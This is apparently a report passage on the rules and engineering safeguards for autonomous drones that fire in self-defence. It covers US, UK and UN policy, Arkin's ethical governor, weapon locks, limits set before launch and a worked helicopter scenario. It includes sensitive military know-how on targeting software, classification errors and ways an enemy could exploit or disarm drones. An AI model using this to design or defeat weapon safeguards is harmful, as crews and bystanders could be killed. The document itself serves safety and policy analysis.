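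These passages come from a chapter about the future, so they don't authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the official did not count their older software as AI.

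In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that Trump was directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. NDTV and Just Security both reported that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09.

Just Security argued in July that the directive needed clearer definitions more than a complete rewrite. One term it wanted clarified was "specific target group". A semi-autonomous weapon may attack such a group, for example a particular formation of tanks, if an operator has selected it. Just Security asked what happens if the formation scatters before the weapon arrives. The same problem arises if an operator authorises a drone before take-off to shoot at whatever chases it. The directive's glossary excludes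 general classes of target from the definition, so that instruction would not count as selecting a target, and the drone would be autonomous.

By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently not announced a revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new headquarters to unite the military's scattered drone programmes by October 2027, but did not mention any change to the rules on autonomy. The Pentagon could have finished a revision and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version, and without a revision it can stay in force until 2033.

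### Delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Under it, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials should grant interim approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

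Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the 5 November version instructed officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. The principle of treating inaction as a risk is sound, since failing to stop an attack can kill people. The instruction could still tilt unsure officials towards approval if they have to justify every refusal in writing but not every approval.

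The Pentagon said that the memorandum does not change the existing rules on when forces may use counter-drone weapons. The delays it addresses are mostly weeks or months of paperwork, and it contains no instruction to fire sooner. The intended targets are drones, so a correct shot kills nobody aboard, but a light aircraft mistaken for a drone would still be at risk.

Interim approval is the part most likely to affect safety. A few tests can show that a weapon hits drones, but they can't show that its false alarm rate is as low as a lone drone needs. Protecting a base full of soldiers could justify a less demanding standard, so interim approval for that use should not carry over to the same weapon on a drone with no one aboard. The memorandum gives some support for this distinction, because it bars a service from repeating a safety review only if the system and its use are the same and no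 material change has created a new risk.

### Britain and the Red Cross

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI requires weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have human involvement that suits the context. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. A drone that fires after losing its link might therefore comply if its limits were tight enough. The policy is less specific than the American one about defending drones, and arguably more permissive about firing after the link is lost.

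The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under these rules, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets could remain legal with restrictions on its use.

A drone that fires at crewed aircraft is harder to classify. If its software looks for helicopters, it may not "directly" target humans, and the American word "materiel" leaves the same gap. The ban on unpredictable weapons might do more to protect the crew. The drone's operators can't know hours in advance what will approach it, so they would struggle to show that they could foresee what it would shoot at. A drone limited to firing at small, fast objects in closed airspace would have a better chance of meeting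 that requirement.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or limits arms considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This opening description covers what a weapon does, not why it fires, so a drone that chose and shot at its own attacker would fit it as well as one sent to destroy a petrol station.

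The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chairman in a UN transcript. The report isn't binding. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on systems that can't comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That account doesn't describe a separate rule for defensive weapons, so the general requirements would presumably apply to them.

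Several late changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on amendments, and that the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability and traceability. It also lost its references to design and development. This was a significant loss for drones that must respond within a second, because people make nearly all the important decisions about them during design.

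Another change narrowed the text's scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. A drone patrolling a disputed sea in peacetime is therefore largely outside that scope, at least until fighting begins.

Governments also disagree about how much supervision the agreed words require. The United States sought flexibility on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Turkey said for the record, in another UN transcript, that the references to control and judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". Under that interpretation, an automatic defence could comply if a person supervised it, or perhaps even if people only set its limits beforehand. A government that wanted to guarantee time for a human veto would need much more specific language.

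Before the convention's Review Conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating rules that could limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. The proposal failed, and the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The experts will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, Anews reported.

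Many countries support binding rules, but some of those whose weapons matter most do not. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where one country can't block a resolution, backed a call for negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among those that opposed binding commitments in Geneva. A treaty without them could still influence what other countries build and buy, but it would not bind the forces that fly Reapers and missile-armed Shaheds.

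The November decision contains no reported exemption for defensive weapons or ban on them. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the next two years would help determine which autonomous weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. Ships' guns and other defences that protect people are strong candidates for the permitted group. Drones that protect only themselves could also be permitted if negotiators write one clause for all "defensive" weapons, as the American drafters came close to doing in 2023.

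## Safeguards in design and use

Eleven seconds gives a person little time to judge a shot, but they may have weeks before take-off to decide which shots a drone could ever fire. Many proposed safeguards therefore move the decision to before take-off. Others make the drone try harmless responses first, hold fire when it lacks information, or call off an interceptor already in the air. No public trial seems to have tested these safeguards on a drone under attack by a crewed aircraft, so the evidence comes from related uses.

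### Limits set before launch

Commanders can restrict a drone's weapon by area, time, type of target and number of shots. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues include geofencing (a boundary in the drone's navigation software) and limits on operating time among the measures that can reduce risk.

An area limit keeps the weapon locked where airliners, air ambulances or friendly aircraft are likely to fly, so the drone can't shoot back there. Area limits have worked underwater, which is an easier setting. In a 2017 paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin describes a US Naval Postgraduate School system that kept uncrewed undersea vehicles out of forbidden regions while they completed a search. But an area limit works only if the drone's position reading is correct. With an error like the one in the misaligned radar near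 Tehran, a drone would apply the right boundary to the wrong airspace, so its weapon should lock whenever its position is in doubt.

A time limit keeps the drone from acting on old information. An officer who has checked the morning's flights can say what is flying in the area at ten o'clock but not at five. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that long missions far from a control station leave operators less aware of what is happening. If a mission runs past the limit, the drone has to fly home without a working weapon.

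Of the safeguards, a limit on target type probably protects helicopter crews best. A commander could allow fire only at objects less than two metres across, which would include most interceptors and exclude crewed aircraft. A crewed attacker could then destroy the drone without being fired at. The limit also fails if the software misjudges an object's size, which can easily happen with only one camera.

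A limit on the number of shots can prevent further mistakes after the first. Blanchard and colleagues note that a malfunction can set off several unintended engagements. But in a saturation attack, a few decoys could use up the allowed shots. The limit also protects people less than it seems to when many drones run the same software. Fifty drones with two shots each could fire a hundred times at harmless aircraft, so a fleet also needs a way to lock every weapon after one doubtful shot.

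### The Swedish test

In a Swedish demonstration in early 2026, a drone chose and struck a target within limits that people had set beforehand. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the test, which used a drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors and software from Scaleout, a Swedish AI company. After someone pressed a button to start the system, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link, though a pilot stood by to take over.

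According to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone relied on a "human-drawn map". Tom's Hardware mentions no map. If there was one, its value as a safeguard depends on what it marked. A map that only shows where to search protects bystanders less than one that also shows where the drone must never strike. Any map can go out of date, for example when a medical helicopter lands at an accident.

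The test was an attack on a ground vehicle, and the standby pilot had minutes to intervene. One successful strike also can't show how often the software would choose wrongly.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software used in what seems to be a separate Swedish test. Parts of the design would have to change for self-defence. The software scores every object it detects and selects the one with the highest score, even when everything in view is harmless, so a defensive weapon would also need a minimum score below which it selects nothing. When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the chase if it finds the target again. This is useful in an attack, but a drone that chases a departing aircraft is no longer defending itself.

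The software estimates distance from how big an object looks and how big that kind of object usually is. Scaleout claims its combined estimates came within 1 to 2 metres of the target's true position. But the method depends on identifying the object correctly. If the software mistook a 12-metre helicopter 1,500 metres away for a one-metre interceptor, it would estimate that the helicopter was 125 metres away.

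### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write their decisions into an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt argues that training can speed up rules of thumb but not careful deliberation, so commanders have to deliberate before an attack. They would first work with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers could slow down a simulated attack to let commanders examine each of the machine's decisions.

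A patrol drone's directive might allow it to fire at a small, fast object if dodging fails, forbid any shot at something that could have a crew, and require the weapon to lock if the link drops. After an accident, investigators could check whether the drone followed the directive and whether the commander should have signed it. The main drawback is that the drone has no good response to an attack the directive doesn't cover. A loosely worded directive could also make an unforeseen shot look as if someone had approved it.

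The medical comparison has a serious weakness because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive puts strangers at risk who never agreed to it. Directives should therefore be able to forbid any shot, but permit shots only at targets the commander could reasonably foresee. Devitt offers a method without prescribing particular limits, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, presented an earlier prototype with a similar purpose, which advised people about their responsibility before a mission.

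Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, consider the usual idea of human control too restrictive for highly autonomous robots. They prefer mission command, in which a leader sets the aim, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to carry out the order. They accept that some of mission command's principles apply to machines only in certain contexts, and they seem poorly suited to a drone defending itself. A lieutenant with orders to shoot down anything that chased the drone would probably still spare an ambulance helicopter, but software would spare it only if designers or commanders had provided for that case.

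### Evade first, fire last

In a graded response, the drone dodges, jams or releases decoys, and fires only if those measures fail. When people may be aboard the attacker, the drone does not fire at all and its owner accepts the loss. This rule can protect a crew that really is attacking the drone, which better recognition can't do.

Jammers and decoys take up weight that could have gone to fuel or sensors, and a hard turn can interrupt the drone's mission. Ukrainian crews have kept shooting down Russian drones fitted with jammers, but nobody outside the armed forces can say how much the jammers help, because there are no public figures for how often similar drones survive with and without them.

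A graded response also fails if taking the steps one by one uses up the available time, so the drone should start dodging and jamming together. It would be worse for the drone to treat an aircraft's continued approach as proof that firing is justified. Jamming an interceptor drone's video feed may make it miss, but a helicopter pilot can look out of the window, so an aircraft that keeps coming despite the jamming may be doing so because it has a crew.

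A drone that guards a convoy can't rely on dodging, because the convoy stays where it is. The drone can still jam and release decoys, but it may have to fire sooner.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Arkin's team at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor", a separate piece of software between a robot's control system and its weapon. The name comes from the device that kept steam engines at a safe speed. It works in six steps:

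1. The control system proposes a lethal action, and the governor intercepts it.
2. The governor turns sensor data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It accepts an identification only if the certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It checks prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the action.
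4. It checks for an obligation to use force, which comes from the rules for that mission. If none applies, it also blocks the action.
5. It searches for a weapon and firing position that would stop the target with the least harm to bystanders. If every option would break a prohibition or do too much harm, it blocks the action.
6. After a block, the robot returns to its mission, and the governor reports which rules stood in the way.

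Because of the fourth step, the governor holds fire unless someone has given it an obligation to use force. A drone would therefore never shoot in its own defence unless its commander had written an obligation to protect it by force. Even then, the governor would not assess whether saving the drone justified killing a pilot.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the most serious objection, which is that the governor works only if the robot classifies people and situations correctly, and even humans find that hard, for example in wars where fighters wear no uniforms. Arkin's team also treated accurate identification as an assumption.

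*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects instead that the governor could block so many legitimate shots that the weapon becomes useless. That would be a serious problem when people need protection, but a minor one when a lone drone is defending only itself. The paper also criticises the governor for never learning by itself, but this is arguably an advantage in a safety check because its rules stay the same after testing.

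The prototype ran in simulation. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use it. Later researchers have mostly tried related ideas in systems other than weapons. Arkin's 2017 paper describes a health-care version for people with Parkinson's disease. It also describes a Bristol system that predicts the results of a robot's possible actions, which was tested on two small humanoid robots. Arkin thought battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away".

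*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program obeys stated rules, to a system that predicts consequences in this way. Such a proof can't show that the program's information is true, so a drone that mislabelled a helicopter as an interceptor could fire on it while obeying its verified rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes tracking how far a machine's behaviour departs from acceptable conduct over time. This could reveal that a drone was becoming more aggressive, but it would do little to protect the first crew the drone fired on.

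### Missing signals, doubtful targets and lost links

A reply from a friendly or civilian transponder should lock the drone's weapon, but the lack of a reply should never unlock it, because a friendly transponder can fail, as the Tornado's did. This rule makes the drone somewhat less protected, because an attacker can imitate a civilian code.

The software also needs an "unknown" label that prevents a shot. The crew of the Vincennes had the opposite default, labelling flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy". If the drone does not fire at unknown objects, a new type of interceptor may get through until engineers have added it to the software. The safeguard fails when the software gives an object the wrong label with high confidence, which can happen with objects missing from its training data.

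Armed drones need a separate rule for when they lose contact with their operators. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Centre for Naval Analyses, told Defense News in *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone would then have only its onboard data as the basis for a strike, which is a problem when conditions change quickly. A lone drone that loses contact should block its weapon from firing at anything that could carry people, keep dodging and return home. A drone that protects a base might keep firing at small, fast objects in closed airspace, because people could die if it stopped.

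Developers tend to advertise drones that carry on as before when they lose their connection. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Scaleout disconnected a computer in its laboratory. The computer kept detecting objects at full speed, stored the results and sent them when the connection returned. The camera and the log should keep running like this, but the weapon should have a separate setting that locks it when the link is lost. The drawback is that an enemy can then disarm a drone by jamming its link.

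### Calling off an interceptor

If an interceptor can abort in flight, a mistake can still be corrected after launch. Blanchard and colleagues list ways to halt an attack among the possible safeguards, but for a drone, the extra time this gives depends on whether an operator or the software makes the decision. In the earlier attack-drone illustration, the interceptor flew for 3 seconds, and sending video to a distant operator and commands back took 2 seconds. The operator would gain about one second. The interceptor's own software could use nearly all three, and it would see the target more clearly as the interceptor got closer, perhaps clearly enough to make out a cockpit or a rotor.

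An abort system adds weight and gives the enemy a signal to imitate. It also can't call off a simple heat-seeking missile that accepts no commands after launch. Even after a successful abort, the interceptor has to come down somewhere.

### Tests and records

Testers should concentrate on rare situations that could kill people, such as a helicopter approaching head-on in fog, a friendly jet with a broken transponder, or a decoy built to provoke a shot. Testing a lone drone might require about 300,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm, which is practical only in simulation. Simulations can leave out the same problems the weapon's designers overlooked, so some trials have to take place outdoors. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog in Sweden challenged its detection software.

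Extra human control can make a test safer than real use. Janes covered a demonstration in which each of eight quadcopters had its own pilot, but only as a safety requirement for the day. Software updates can also make test results obsolete. Scaleout promotes a system that sends new recognition models to whole swarms "without manual intervention". A self-defending weapon should have to pass the helicopter tests again with each new model before using it, even if that delays improvements against new interceptors.

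If a drone mistakenly attacks an aircraft with people aboard, its records can help prevent another accident. For each detection, Scaleout's drone stores the object's type, its place in the image, the confidence and the time. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* also advertises a "complete audit trail" of its models. Investigators would need the original images too, because an entry reading "interceptor, 97%" doesn't show what was actually there. They would also need the limits in force at the time and any commands from the operator. The drone should send a short version of these records before it is destroyed, and encrypt the rest in case an enemy captures it.

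### Twenty seconds with a helicopter

Suppose an armed surveillance drone is patrolling alone in peacetime when an unidentified helicopter with four people aboard approaches at 60 m/s. The camera first tracks it at 1,500 metres. A shot would be useless once the helicopter is within 300 metres, which leaves 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. The commander has limited the weapon to one patrol area, four hours, two shots and objects less than two metres across. The operator must also approve every shot.

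| Time | True distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,500 m | The software gives a 70% chance that the object is a small interceptor |
| 1 s | 1,440 m | The drone queries the object's transponder and gets no reply; the weapon stays locked and the operator gets an alert |
| 2–5 s | 1,380–1,200 m | The drone swerves 20 metres sideways and starts jamming |
| 6 s | 1,140 m | The object's movement in the image shows that it is too far away, and so too large, to be a small interceptor |
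| 12 s | 780 m | The software gives a 90% chance that the object is a helicopter; the drone keeps turning away |
| 20 s | 300 m | The drone has not fired, and it has sent its record |

The swerve helps the drone identify the object as well as escape it. If the object keeps its course, a 20-metre swerve to the side shifts it by about 11 degrees in the camera's view when it is 100 metres away, but by only about 1 degree at 1,200 metres. A cheap drone with one camera could make this check, although it would be unreliable if a pursuer turned at the same moment.

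Without that check, a confident error could defeat several safeguards together. Suppose the software gave a 99.95% chance that the helicopter was an interceptor. The helicopter would pass the 99.9% threshold, and it would also pass the two-metre limit if the software took its size from the same mistaken label. The only remaining barrier to launch would be the approval of an operator who might see only a dot labelled "interceptor". But if the link to the operator failed, the drone would hold fire, whereas a drone that gave the operator only a veto would shoot.

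If all the safeguards work, the worst likely result is that the helicopter destroys the drone. If the drone were guarding a convoy of ten people, however, holding fire could get all ten killed. The commander would then have good reason to accept a lower threshold for firing, but should also keep friendly helicopters away from the route and put the operator in the convoy, with a view of the sky.

### An enemy who counts on restraint

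If an enemy learned that lone drones never fire automatically at crewed aircraft, it could hunt the drones with helicopters. It could also build interceptors that resemble light aircraft, or jam a drone's link so that its weapon locks. Over a long war, an air force might lose many drones that would have survived if they had been allowed to fire sooner.

But the restraint would apply only to automatic fire by a drone that isn't protecting anyone. In wartime, a person could still approve a shot at an enemy helicopter, and fighters or ground batteries could attack it too, so its crew could not count on being safe. The drone could also dodge unpredictably while its decisions to fire stayed predictable. An enemy could also exploit a quick trigger by luring a drone into shooting at an airliner, which would harm the drone's owner far more than losing the drone.

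This reply is weaker when a drone is scarce and people depend on it, and weakest when the drone is guarding people directly. If an enemy knew that a convoy's guard drone would never fire at anything shaped like a helicopter, it could exploit this to kill the people in the convoy. The commander needs different settings for that mission and has good reason to keep them secret.

### Which safeguards need a person in time

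Some safeguards stop working once an operator no longer has time to veto the drone's response. The table compares the 20-second attack, in which an operator has about 11 seconds to veto, with the rocket that arrives in 0.6 seconds.

| Safeguard | Person needed during the attack? | Operator has 11 s | Rocket arrives in 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Yes | Can stop a mistake about a single object | No shot, so the drone may be lost |
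| Veto | Yes | Can stop a mistake if the operator is paying attention | The drone fires unchecked |
| Abort by a distant operator | Yes | Adds about 1 s | No use |
| Limits on area, duration and shots | No | Work | Work |
| Holding fire when unsure | No | Works if the software's confidence is accurate | Probably blocks the shot, because classification takes too long |
| Weapon lock after link loss | No | Works | Works if the drone has already detected the loss |
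| Automatic abort | No | Adds up to 3 s | No use |

Human approval of strikes works best when the operator can choose when to attack. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports a company's claim that one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised their strikes, which hit three targets at once. When drones defend themselves, the attacker sets the timing, and three aircraft may arrive before the operator has had time to look at even one of them.

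Safeguards that work without an operator during an attack are faster, but several depend on the same camera and software. An operator therefore helps most by providing information from another source, such as a flight plan or a view of the sky. When a drone protects people from rockets, no operator can respond in time, so its safety has to come from limits on where it operates and what it can shoot at.
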